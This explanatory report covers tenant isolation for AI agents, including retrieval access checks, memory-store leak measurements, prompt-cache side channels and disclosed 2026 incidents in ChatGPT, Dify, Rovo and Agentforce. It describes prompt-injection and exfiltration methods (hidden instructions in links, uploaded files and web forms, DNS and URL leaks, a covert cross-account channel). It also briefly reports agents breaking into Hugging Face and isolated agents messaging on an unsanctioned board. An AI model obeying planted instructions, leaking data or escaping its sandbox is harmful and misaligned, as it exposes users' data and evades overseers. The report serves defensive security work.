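A database index lets the software go straight to hotel 7's rows instead of reading the whole table. A filter for several hotels can lose this advantage. The scope arrives as a list, and the obvious way to check whether a row's hotel is on the list passes each row's hotel number through a function, which forces the database to scan the entire index. Baig and colleagues measured a median time of 5,781 milliseconds for this kind of filter with a list of three tenants.

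Their repair turns the list into a small temporary table and joins it to the reservations, so the database looks up each hotel separately. The repaired query returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, and the original was 57 times slower. The repair works only where the tenant column has an index, and about one fifth of the tables they checked had no such index.

The production system cannot use the repair, because its module writes the list of hotels directly into each query. These queries were reasonably fast for small lists, but their median time rose from 1.1 seconds for 10 tenants to 10 seconds for 15, as the database switched to a less suitable index. At 30 tenants it was 10.8 seconds, so the manager with 40 hotels would probably wait at least that long for each such query. The stronger design, with filtered views, took 1.5 seconds for 20 tenants. The researchers attribute the jump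 to the lack of an index covering both the tenant and whether a record has been deleted. They could not add one to check, because they had only a read-only copy.

The system also opens a new database connection for each request, because a reused connection might carry one user's scope into another user's session. Opening each connection took 638 milliseconds over the researchers' remote link, and would take less time if the server and database were in the same place.

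### Relevant documents that the user may not read

An agent also obtains information by searching documents, where the model does not need to name a tenant at all. Ranking by relevance ignores who owns each text. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. For a query q from user u, a secure search of a collection D should return

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

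Here θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. A document must pass both tests.

Arceo and Narsing tested this with 300 documents belonging to three invented tenants. They sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant looked for another's documents. Without access checks, 98% to 100% of the queries returned something the user was not allowed to see, which is unsurprising because the users were looking for other tenants' documents. With the checks, none did. Another 90 queries containing prompt injections retrieved another tenant's data in 62% to 80% of cases without the checks and in none with them. The wording of an injection did not affect the check, which depends on the user's identity and the document's owner.

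The zeros show that the check worked when its inputs were correct. The test used a simple stand-in for the login service, and every document had a reliable ownership label. A real service could get the login or the label wrong.

The checks added about 19 milliseconds to each search, including 14 to confirm the user's identity. This was a small delay compared with the several seconds the model took to answer. But Arceo and Narsing also recommend running the agent's whole loop of model calls and tool calls on the provider's server, because a compromised customer application could skip a check it was supposed to perform. Moving the loop to the server added about three seconds in their tests, much more than the checks did.

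One database in the tests removed other tenants' documents only after it had selected the closest matches. Its searches found everything they should have when it held 100 passages, but only 0.2% when it held 50,000. No data leaked, but an agent using that database would rarely have found its own company's refund policy.

### The case for detecting injections

Another approach is to make models recognise and ignore injections, and models have become much better at this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers complete prevention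 impossible in general but sees real progress in specific cases.

Resistance to injection also protects against harms that tenant isolation does not prevent. For example, an injected note could make the agent cancel a booking at hotel 7, where it is supposed to be working. Monitoring also helps because, as David C notes, attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may give early warning.

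Attack success rates vary widely between models and between tests. Schneier reports a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But Luna did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests of injections hidden in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna in those tests.

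Companies with many routine cases may also choose cheaper models, which tend to resist injections less. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models against injections disguised as part of the task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the forbidden action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

Baig and colleagues support detection as an additional defence but object to relying on it for isolation. Even a low failure rate produces breaches at high volume. If a fraction f of attacks succeeds and N attacks arrive independently, then

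P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

OpenAI reports that about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat with GPT-5.6 Sol succeed. At that rate, 2,000 attacks would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The rate can also change whenever a company switches models. In the hotel tests, moving from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.6 would have made the agent safer, while moving from Claude to Gemini would have made it much less safe.

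Some requests contain nothing a detector could flag. A manager would normally want the comparison between the two hotels. Whether the agent should have answered depended on what the session was for, so only a rule about permission could determine that.

OpenAI takes nearly the same position. According to Fortune (2025), it wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that filters usually miss sophisticated attacks, because recognising one is like recognising a lie without the necessary context. The company says safety training stops most of the attacks it knows of, but still advises developers to limit the damage from those that succeed. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds while a separate system caps the amount.

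### Arguments that have to stay

The tenant argument can be removed because the server can identify the tenant in another way, but this does not work for the amount of a refund, which depends on the case. Mellafe Zuvic proposes keeping such arguments and checking their values against a policy that the model cannot alter. He examined three widely used toolkits for building agents, including one from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but none checked by default whether the payment or account in a call was permitted.

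His program, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It rejects tools that are not on a list, accounts the operator has not approved, amounts above a ceiling, and payments without a reference number to prevent duplicates. In tests it blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted its attacks over 40 rounds. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version had let through an amount that was not a number because it used only a simple comparison with the ceiling. These are small tests by the program's author, but they cover a kind of error developers can easily make.

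The same approach could protect the hotels. If the server had compared the hotel argument with the one hotel in use, instead of with all three in the credential, it would have refused the request for the second hotel. Removing the argument is better in one respect, because programmers cannot then forget the check when they add a new tool.

### When the agent can write tools

Baig and colleagues assume that an attacker controls everything the model does, so their argument for isolation covers every possible sequence of calls. When an agent learns, changes such as a new lesson in memory, a rearranged workflow or retrained weights can only affect which calls it makes, so the provider doesn't have to prove isolation again after each one.

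New tools are different because the argument depends on what the tools can do. It holds only if all data passes through the filter, the scope stays fixed during a connection, no connection carries one user's scope into another's session, and administrators have granted the right permissions. The threat model excludes attackers who can run code on the server, but if an agent writes a tool and the provider installs it there, an attacker's text may have influenced that code. The researchers did not test such agents, but their design implies the following results.

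| Where the new tool runs | What it can reach | Whether isolation holds |
|---|---|---|
| In a sandbox, with access only to the existing tools | The same filtered data as before | Yes, because the tool only makes a new sequence of permitted calls |
| In a sandbox that also contains other credentials or an editable scope | Whatever those credentials or that scope allow | No, as the 12 forgeries showed |
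| On the server, with the filter in a software module | A database account that can read every row | No, if the tool opens its own connection |
| On the server, with filtered views in MySQL, the database that the hotel system uses | Filtered views whose scope the account can change | No, if the tool changes the scope |
| On the server, with a database that locks the scope for each connection | Rows within the locked scope | Yes, unless the tool can open a new connection and set another scope |

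A provider can therefore let an agent write new tools without weakening isolation if those tools run in a sandbox and reach data only through the existing ones. The retailer still needs to review the new tools, since agents often write unsafe code, but under these limits a faulty tool could expose only data the agent was already permitted to read.

Tools that run on the server need a check before each release. Baig and colleagues used automated code analysis to confirm that every tool with database access went through the filter, and they advise repeating the analysis continuously. Mellafe Zuvic's program would block a new tool until the operator added it to the list. He also insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. The list would offer no protection if an agent could edit it while improving itself. Arceo and Narsing point out that a provider's server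 cannot enforce its rules on tools that run on the customer's own machines.

The argument also covers only data leaving the database. If the agent reads guest records while working for hotel 7 and saves a summary to memory, the database filter does not control who retrieves that summary later. The memory store needs its own ownership labels and checks, but a lesson drawn from several hotels has no single owner. Arceo and Narsing exclude from their guarantee anything a model learned in training, because the model can repeat it without searching any document.

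## Measurements of leakage through memory, search and shared caches

Some research groups have measured how well memory services keep entries apart, and others have measured what leaks from the caches that model providers use to reduce computation. Several of the leaks found in 2026 occurred within the boundary the provider enforces, for example between groups of agents inside one tenant, or between customers of a firm that has a single account.

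### How a memory store separates entries

A memory service usually keeps everyone's entries in one store and separates them by identifiers, such as the user an entry concerns, the agent that wrote it, and the session or application it came from. In MemClaw, a commercial memory service, each agent belongs to a fleet, a group of agents that work together, and each fleet belongs to a tenant. An entry's scope determines whether one agent, one fleet or the whole tenant may read it.

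Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, write down the rule that such a service must obey. If a request by agent a returns an entry w with scope s, then the policy G must entitle a to read entries with that scope:

w ∈ results(a) ⟹ auth(a, s, G)

Any returned entry that breaks this rule is a leak. The rule has to hold for every way of retrieving entries from the store. MemClaw has two, search by meaning and direct lookup by identifier.

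If the refund firm is the tenant, retailers A and B might be just two fleets inside it. In that case, only the boundary between fleets keeps A's lessons from reaching B.

### Searches that returned out-of-scope entries

On 30 May 2026, Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, which their own group built. They set up 24 agents in four fleets of six, all in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its whole fleet and one for itself alone. Every agent then searched for the text of all eight secrets, which made 192 searches. The access scopes permitted 28 of these to succeed, because all six agents in a fleet could read the fleet's secret but only the agent that wrote the private secret could read it. Of the other 164 searches, 72 returned the secret anyway, a leak rate of 43.9%. Four of the 28 permitted searches failed to return the secret.

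The researchers describe all 164 searches as crossing fleets, but their design implies that 20 came from agents in the writer's own fleet looking for its private secret. Even if all 20 leaked, at least 52 of the 144 searches from other fleets also leaked.

In another experiment, an agent wrote 40 facts for its fleet, and two agents from other fleets searched for each one. All 80 searches failed, while agents in the writer's own fleet found the facts in 117 of 120 attempts. This experiment tested only the fleet boundary, whereas the 43.9% includes breaches of both the agent and fleet boundaries. Both experiments took place inside one tenant, so neither measured whether one tenant can read another's entries, which is what two companies with separate accounts would most want to know. Margalit and colleagues say that MemClaw rejects such requests, but they leave the measurement to future work.

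With so few searches, a measured rate can differ from the true one by chance. The researchers therefore give a 95% Wilson interval for each rate, using a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For x leaks in n searches, with p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 72 leaks in 164 searches, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 36.5% to 51.6%. The simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width when there are no leaks, which would wrongly imply that 80 searches without a leak prove the service never leaks. Wilson's upper limit in that case is z²/(n + z²), or 4.6% for 80 searches, so the result is compatible with a service that leaks in one such search out of 22. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,800 searches without a leak.

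The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the experiments, and Margalit and colleagues don't offer another explanation. The formula also treats the 164 searches as independent, although they concerned only eight secrets. If the wording of one secret made it easy to find, many searches would have leaked it, and the interval would understate the uncertainty.

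### Direct lookup with a tenant-wide key

Direct lookup returned the secret in all 164 cases where the agent and fleet scopes did not permit access. This result is less informative than the search result, although it looks worse. The researchers used a tenant-wide key, which is designed to open every entry in the tenant. The key did not identify any agent, so the service had no narrower permission to enforce.

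The searches also used a tenant-wide key, with a filter that named the searching agent's fleet. The 43.9% therefore shows that the filter did not reliably limit a tenant-wide key to that fleet. The rate may be different for an agent with its own key.

To test whether narrower keys would help with lookup, the researchers issued keys to individual agents. One agent, which could write in its own fleet but had no permission to read from others, still fetched another fleet's entry. The service had identified the agent correctly but checked only that the entry belonged to the same tenant. The operator fixed this fault the next day. In a retest, all 36 unauthorized lookups failed, and 36 lookups by agents with permission to read across fleets succeeded. The retest did not cover search, and with no leaks in 36 attempts, the Wilson interval for the leak rate still extends to 9.6%.

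The study also found that MemClaw rejects new entries that nearly duplicate old ones before it checks for contradictions. It could therefore refuse a correction and keep an outdated rule, because sentences such as "The return period is 60 days" and "The return period is 30 days" are almost the same text. MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 entries in the test, though repetitive wording in the test data accounts for some of the rejections. In all 90 cases where it accepted both versions of a fact, the newer one replaced the older.

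### Records that leave through a tool

Private records can leak even when access control works. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that kept a separate memory for each user, which no other user could reach. The paper attributes this arrangement to OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory company Mem0. The agents also called tools run by outside developers, and agents often include remembered facts in such calls. For example, an agent that books a medical appointment may pass the user's health conditions to the booking tool. A dishonest developer can build a tool that induces the agent to send far more than the task needs.

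The victim is the person whose agent calls the tool. The researchers simulated this with memories of 200 records, drawn from either medical conversations or personal-assistant chats. On the medical records, with the tool in frequent use, the developer recovered 80.0% of the memory when GPT-5-mini ran the agent, 75.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% with a DeepSeek model. When users called the tool only 20 times, the developer still recovered 47.0%. If many people used the same tool, the developer could also link records to individual users.

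No entitlement check failed here, because the agent was allowed to read its user's memory and did so while serving that user. The agent again had more authority than the request needed.

Gao and colleagues built these agents themselves, so the percentages don't describe any product. The 80.0% also assumes 200 uses of the tool. The agent answered the user's actual question properly in only 61.5% of those uses, so a company that watched for failed requests might have noticed the problem.

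Exposure rose with the number of records the agent retrieved at a time, from about 60% of the memory at two records to 90.5% at six. Retrieving fewer records therefore helps, but not enough. Checking the values in outgoing calls, as Mellafe Zuvic does for payments, should help more when a tool needs little information. For example, a courier's tracking tool needs a tracking number, and if a gateway lets nothing else through, the agent cannot send the tool a shopper's history. Calls to a tool that takes free text are much harder to check. The potential harm is also greater when memory covers a whole retailer, because one call on behalf of one shopper could expose others who never used the tool.

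### A test in which no attack succeeded

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an enterprise with three departments as tenants. Human resources held salary records, finance held budget plans and forecasts, and research and development held notes on proprietary algorithms. Each department had its own copy of a language model and its own documents. The researchers asked one department's model for another's secrets, such as what employees in human resources earn, and report that no prompt succeeded.

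This result is very weak evidence because the paper doesn't report how many prompts it tested. It counts 127 test runs, but all of them belong to its other experiments, so we can't calculate a confidence interval for the leak rate. If none of the prompts caused a leak, the upper limit would be 28% for ten prompts and 0.4% for 1,000. The design also made a leak nearly impossible, since nobody had given the finance model any salary records to reveal. A harder test would put all three departments' documents in one index and check whether the filters still prevented leaks.

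Zhang and colleagues learned more from testing the surrounding infrastructure, because some of those tests exposed security failures. Guessed or leaked passwords opened a tenant's database in 2 of 35 attempts, and 2 of 20 log entries visible to a tenant exposed data they should not have. The paper averages the two results to a 92% success rate at preventing leaks. The average doesn't reflect how much the failures may differ in severity, since one database password can expose everything a department has stored.

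The table gives Wilson intervals for the failures in both studies.

| Study | What the test tried to reach | Leaks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues | Secrets outside the searching agent's scope, by search | 72 of 164 | 36.5% to 51.6% |
| Margalit and colleagues | Another fleet's facts, by search | 0 of 80 | 0% to 4.6% |
| Margalit and colleagues | Another fleet's entries, by lookup after the repair | 0 of 36 | 0% to 9.6% |
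| Zhang and colleagues | A tenant's database, with guessed or leaked passwords | 2 of 35 | 1.6% to 18.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Improper data in a tenant's view of the logs | 2 of 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% |

The system named in the paper's title deletes a conversation and its documents when the session ends. Deletion mostly worked, but files remained on the user's device in 3 of 30 crash tests and on the server in 4 of 30 tests of network and server failures. Deleting every session also prevents an agent from learning from past sessions, so this protection is better suited to occasional work with a confidential document than to an agent that handles refunds.

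### What a fast answer can reveal

Customers who share only a model can still learn something about each other. For each token in a prompt, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. These numbers depend only on the text up to that point, so two prompts have the same keys and values until their wording diverges. Providers store them in a key-value cache and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. This saves a lot of computation, because an agent's requests tend to start with the same long instructions and tool descriptions.

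Reuse makes the response start sooner. If all customers share the cache, a fast response to text that a customer has never sent before suggests that somebody else sent it recently. Response time is therefore a side channel. Some services also report how many tokens came from the cache, so the customer doesn't need to measure the time. A competitor that obtained what it believes are A's confidential refund instructions could use the cache to confirm that someone is using that exact text, though not who.

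Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They compared 250 response times for text the provider had already processed with 250 for new random text. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

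Gu and colleagues reported caching only when a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. This makes false alarms very unlikely, but such a strict threshold could have missed weak signals at the other nine providers. They told the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

### What has changed since the audit

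Commercial services now keep a separate cache for each organisation, workspace or account, according to Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*. One way to do this is with a salt, a value that the service mixes into the labels of cached text. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each a key:

key₁ = H(salt, block₁)

keyᵢ = H(keyᵢ₋₁, blockᵢ)

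Here H is a hash function, which turns its input into a short fingerprint. A different salt changes the first key and therefore every key after it, so identical prompts from two customers no longer match. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) tested a similar design by removing its parts in turn, and found that the salt alone was necessary and sufficient for the isolation.

This protects accounts from each other, but many companies reach a model through a relay, a service that forwards its customers' requests to several providers. If the relay uses one credential for all its customers, the provider treats them as one account. *CacheProbe* (2026) tested the relay OpenRouter with three providers and found that, in OpenRouter's default mode, all three shared caches between OpenRouter accounts. The sharing disappeared when customers connected to the provider directly or supplied their own provider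 key.

In a broader test on OpenRouter, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026, *KeyPooling*) found that one account could detect another's cached text for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried 33.7% of token volume. They also examined five open-source programs for running a relay, and none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. On one live route, they recovered a short piece of planted text without using any knowledge of its content, so an attacker can sometimes recover text as well as confirm a guess. They controlled all the accounts whose text they tried to detect.

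The refund firm is in the same position as a relay if it serves A and B through one account. It can separate its customers' caches only up to a point, because OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace and allows each organisation 100 workspaces. If a firm has N customers and D separate caches, some cache must serve at least N/D customers, so with 500 retailers and 100 workspaces, at least one workspace holds five or more retailers.

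Sun and colleagues conclude that the customer's verified identity must accompany every cache lookup and every write. A firm that runs its own model with vLLM can do this by sending a different salt for each retailer. It must also check any relay in between, because a later step that drops or replaces the identity reopens the leak.

### The price of separate caches

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) objected that ending all sharing would throw away the savings in computing and cost. How much a provider loses by separating customers depends on how often each one returns. Suppose n retailers use the same instructions, and each sends m requests while the text stays in the cache. The model would process the instructions nm times with no cache, n times with separate caches and once with a shared cache. Separate caches therefore keep this share of the shared cache's saving:

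(nm − n) / (nm − 1) ≈ 1 − 1/m

Separate caches for each retailer keep about 95% of the saving when each retailer sends 20 requests, and none when each sends one. Providers say they keep cached text for between about five minutes and 24 hours, so separation loses little of the saving for a busy retailer but may remove all of it for a quiet one. On the graphics processor that Sun and Xiao tested, caching the first 1,024 tokens of a request saved 68 milliseconds, and caching the first 4,096 saved about 300.

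One compromise is to share the public beginning of a prompt and keep everything after it separate for each customer. Sun and colleagues modelled this on 5,713 recorded requests and found that it raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes a similar split and claims that customers can be isolated and still reuse some of each other's cached data. Both approaches depend on correctly deciding which text is public. Sun and Xiao point out that even a cached copy of a published document can reveal what somebody asked about, because an agent chooses documents based on the user's private question.

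Other designs keep a shared cache but restrict or hide its use. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) lets one customer reuse another's text once, then flags the text to cut later reuse short. Sun and Xiao tested how well an outsider could still tell whether a text was in the cache. They measured the outsider's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is there minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. The advantage against CacheSolidarity was about 0.98.

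Delaying a fast response to match a slow one doesn't solve the problem either. The processor still finishes early, so the requests waiting behind it do too, and an outsider who sent some of those requests can notice. Random delays on every response reduced the advantage to 0.1 only when they averaged between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds, at least nine times the timing difference they were meant to hide.

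Sun and Xiao prove that this conflict is general for customers within ordinary rate limits. If sharing makes a customer's service noticeably better, the improvement itself tells that customer something about what others have sent. Let ε be the largest advantage the provider allows, k the number of other accounts that use a text, and R the range of whatever the customer values, such as response time up to a ten-second limit. Then

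gain from sharing the text ≤ Rkε

With one other account and ε = 0.01, sharing can cut the average response time by at most a tenth of a second. With ε = 0, the customer gains nothing, although the provider may still save some energy. The experiments ran on the researchers' own machines, so they don't show how easily anyone could detect cached text at a commercial service. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another. They would allow wider sharing only as an explicit option that states the loss of privacy. Retailers A and B could then decide whether faster answers are worth that loss.

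## Disclosed failures in deployed agent services

In 2026, security researchers published attacks on agent products that companies were already using, including ChatGPT, Atlassian's Rovo and Salesforce's Agentforce. The attacks fall into two groups. In a cross-customer failure, one customer or account can reach another's data or influence its session. In an outbound leak, customers stay separated, but an outsider gets an agent to send out data belonging to the customer it is serving. The two need different fixes. Better tenant isolation would stop retailer B from reading retailer A's orders, but it would not stop A's own agent from posting them to a stranger's website.

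### Two ChatGPT accounts and one package store

ChatGPT runs code for a user in a container with no direct connection to the internet. Code often depends on add-on packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal store that ran on JFrog Artifactory. Containers from different accounts could all contact this store, though not one another.

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which describes how data could pass between accounts through this store. Artifactory lets users attach properties, named pieces of text, to a stored file. Each container held login details for downloading packages, and IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* reports that these also let it change some properties. The researchers wrote a property from one account's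 container and read it from another's moments later. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* adds that they could send longer data by splitting it into pieces and reassembling it at the other end.

The attacker could not use this channel to access anyone's email without first getting an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained the instruction, or use a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its configuration.

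When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it but also fetched the attacker's command from the store, carried it out and wrote the result back as a property. In the demonstration, the command was to read email from the victim's connected Gmail account, and the attacker's own ChatGPT session collected the result. The attacker didn't need a stolen password or a server. The answer showed a small "Talked to Gmail" label, but only after ChatGPT had read the mail, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026).

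The attack worked because the model followed a planted instruction and because two accounts could write to the same service. Read-only credentials would have closed this channel. Giving each account its own microVM would not have helped, since both could still have written to the service.

OpenAI shut down the store, and the channel had already stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report. The researchers carried out the reported theft themselves as a demonstration, so it shows that the attack was possible but not whether anyone else had used it.

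It was also the second hidden route out of ChatGPT's code environment that Check Point had found that year. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published in March, describes the first, a path to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could use it to send a user's messages and uploaded files to an outside server, rather than to another account. In both cases, the container had no ordinary internet access, but a supporting service or connection provided another way out.

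Agents can also use such a route without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. This is a warning for providers that rely on separate sandboxes, because the agents could communicate once they had somewhere to leave messages. However, all the agents were OpenAI's own, so this was not a failure of isolation between customers.

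### Four missing checks in Dify

Dify is an open-source platform for building AI applications. Companies have built more than a million applications on it, according to SecurityWeek. They can run the software themselves or use Dify's shared cloud service. In June 2026, *DifyTap*, by the security company Zafran, described four flaws that the company's researchers had found in Dify. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software flaws.

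| Flaw | What Dify failed to check | What an attacker could do | Crosses tenants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing (CVE-2026-41947) | Whether the application belonged to the caller's tenant | Receive the messages and replies of another tenant's application | Yes |
| Plugins (CVE-2026-41948) | Whether a request stayed within the caller's tenant | Reach internal functions of the plugin service for another tenant | Yes |
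| File preview (CVE-2026-41949) | Whether the caller was allowed to read the file | Read the beginning of another tenant's document | Yes |
| File attachment (CVE-2026-41950) | Whether the file belonged to the caller or to someone else in the same tenant | Attach another user's file to a chat and ask the chatbot what it contains | No |

The tracing flaw was the most serious. Developers use tracing to find faults by recording what an application receives and answers. OSV's *CVE-2026-41947* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes how a user with editing rights could set up tracing for any tenant's application. An attacker could have another company's conversations sent to himself for as long as the setting remained. OSV gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. If retailer A had built its refund agent on the service, the attacker would have received its shoppers'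 complaints, addresses and order numbers without touching A's order database.

Sources differ on whether the attacker needed to log in. SC Media's *4 vulnerabilities in Dify expose cross-tenant data* says no login was needed, while OSV describes the attacker as a logged-in user. The difference hardly matters on the cloud service, because anyone could register for free, as CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41948* points out.

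The plugin flaw arose because Dify inserted text from users' requests into internal web addresses without cleaning it properly. An attacker could add dots that mean "go up one level" to leave his own tenant's section and reach another's, and he needed only the other tenant's identifier to do so. SecurityBrief Asia reports that one route required no login and accepted whichever tenant identifier the user sent. Baig and colleagues' second rule, to take the tenant from a signed credential, would have prevented this.

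All four flaws were ordinary programming errors, like the forgotten filters that Baig and colleagues warn about, and an attacker could exploit them without fooling a language model. Such errors are easier to fix than a model's vulnerability to prompt injection, because programmers can add the missing check and test it on every route that uses it.

The file-attachment flaw stayed within one tenant, but it could still expose A's files to B if the refund firm served both retailers through one Dify account. A clerk at B who had the identifier of one of A's files could attach that file to a chat and ask for its contents. The lookup fault in MemClaw had a similar cause.

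Zafran also found that Dify had used a version of PDFium, a program for reading PDF files, for more than 18 months after a serious flaw in it was disclosed. Any end user could trigger the flaw by uploading a malicious PDF. SC Media reports that standard security scanners missed the old version because of how Dify had included the code. A provider whose refund agent accepts PDF receipts from shoppers needs to know which program opens them.

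MITRE's *CVE-2026-41947* (2026) lists the tracing flaw's exploitation status on 2 June as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a working method was public but the assessors had no evidence of active attacks. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41948* (2026) gives the plugin flaw the same status on 18 May. Both assessments reflect what was known on those dates, and attackers may have used the flaws unnoticed.

The reports also disagree about which version fixed the flaws. Zafran lists all four as patched in version 1.15.0. SecurityBrief Asia says version 1.14.2 patched all but the plugin flaw. SC Media says 1.14.2 patched all four but still recommends a firewall rule against the plugin flaw. Version 1.15.0 or later is therefore the safer choice for a company that runs its own copy. On a cloud service, the provider installs the patch for every customer at once, which is one security advantage of sharing a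 system.

### A link and a file that steered Rovo

Rovo is an assistant that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores company documents. It can also connect to services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. On 7 August 2026, researchers at Varonis, a data-security company, disclosed RovoBlast, a vulnerability that could leak data out of Rovo. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* describes how it worked.

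Rovo put text carried in a web link into its chat box, so an attacker could write a prompt into a link and send it to an employee who was already logged in. The attack took one click, and Rovo showed no warning and did not ask for confirmation. The attacker did not need to know the victim's organisation, because Atlassian filled in the default one if the link left it blank.

The prompt told Rovo to find internal material and pass it to its research agent, which could browse websites over several steps. That agent then sent the material to an outside page. Because all of these steps ran inside one agent, the log looked like ordinary web research. Varonis called Rovo's protection against untrusted prompts "almost non-existent".

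In the demonstration, the researchers took a private API key from Confluence. Such a key gives a program access to another service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Atlassian fixed the flaw on its servers on 8 July and that the report earned a $6,000 bounty. Rovo could retrieve only what the victim was already permitted to see, so a click by an administrator would have exposed more than one by a new employee. The researchers had not shown a way to bypass those permissions and reach the rest of the organisation's data.

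Rovo still leaked data after Atlassian's repair. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a second leak, which the security company PromptArmor had reported to Atlassian on 23 May. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. The guide contains hidden instructions for Rovo to add the contents of tickets and documents to the end of a web address and then open it. The attacker owns the website, so they can read the data in its log of requested addresses. A user who returns to the chat later sees only the suggested ticket changes.

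The attack still worked when an organisation switched off web search, because the setting stopped Rovo from searching but not from opening web pages. An administrator who tested only whether Rovo could search would have wrongly concluded that the setting blocked the attack. PromptArmor says Atlassian acknowledged its report but then sent nothing further for more than two months, and that Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

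Companies cannot completely remove Rovo from Atlassian's products. Varonis advises them to disconnect services that Rovo doesn't need, keep legal, personnel and financial material out of its reach, and disable browsing where staff don't use it. These restrictions reduce the damage without relying on the model to detect a bad instruction, but they also make the assistant less useful.

### Agentforce after an earlier fix

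Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer and sales records, and its Agentforce service runs agents on those records. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the security company Zenity disclosed an outbound leak on 24 September under the name SalesBleed. The leak started with a Web-to-Lead form, which businesses put on their public websites to collect potential customers' details.

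An attacker typed instructions into a form, and Salesforce saved them as part of a new sales record. When an agent later processed the record during normal work, it followed the instructions, looked up other companies' names and the sizes of their deals, and sent them out. No employee had to click anything, and the attacker never logged in to Salesforce. An attacker could use the "reason for return" box in a refund form the same way.

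Salesforce already had a control against this kind of leak. In 2025 another security company, Noma Security, had reported a similar leak called ForcedLeak. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* says that Salesforce responded by preventing agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. SalesBleed got around that kind of control through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find a website's numerical address. The attacker puts the stolen data into the name of a website he controls. When the victim's computer looks up that name, the lookup carries the data to the attacker's server.

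Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished repairing it on 18 August. The repair again stopped the leak by blocking the route the agent used to send data out. But the agent still reads text from strangers and can still query sales records, so the attack could work again if another outbound route has been overlooked. Zenity requested only company names and deal sizes in its demonstration, but the same query tool could reach contacts and other records.

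### Agents that enlist other agents

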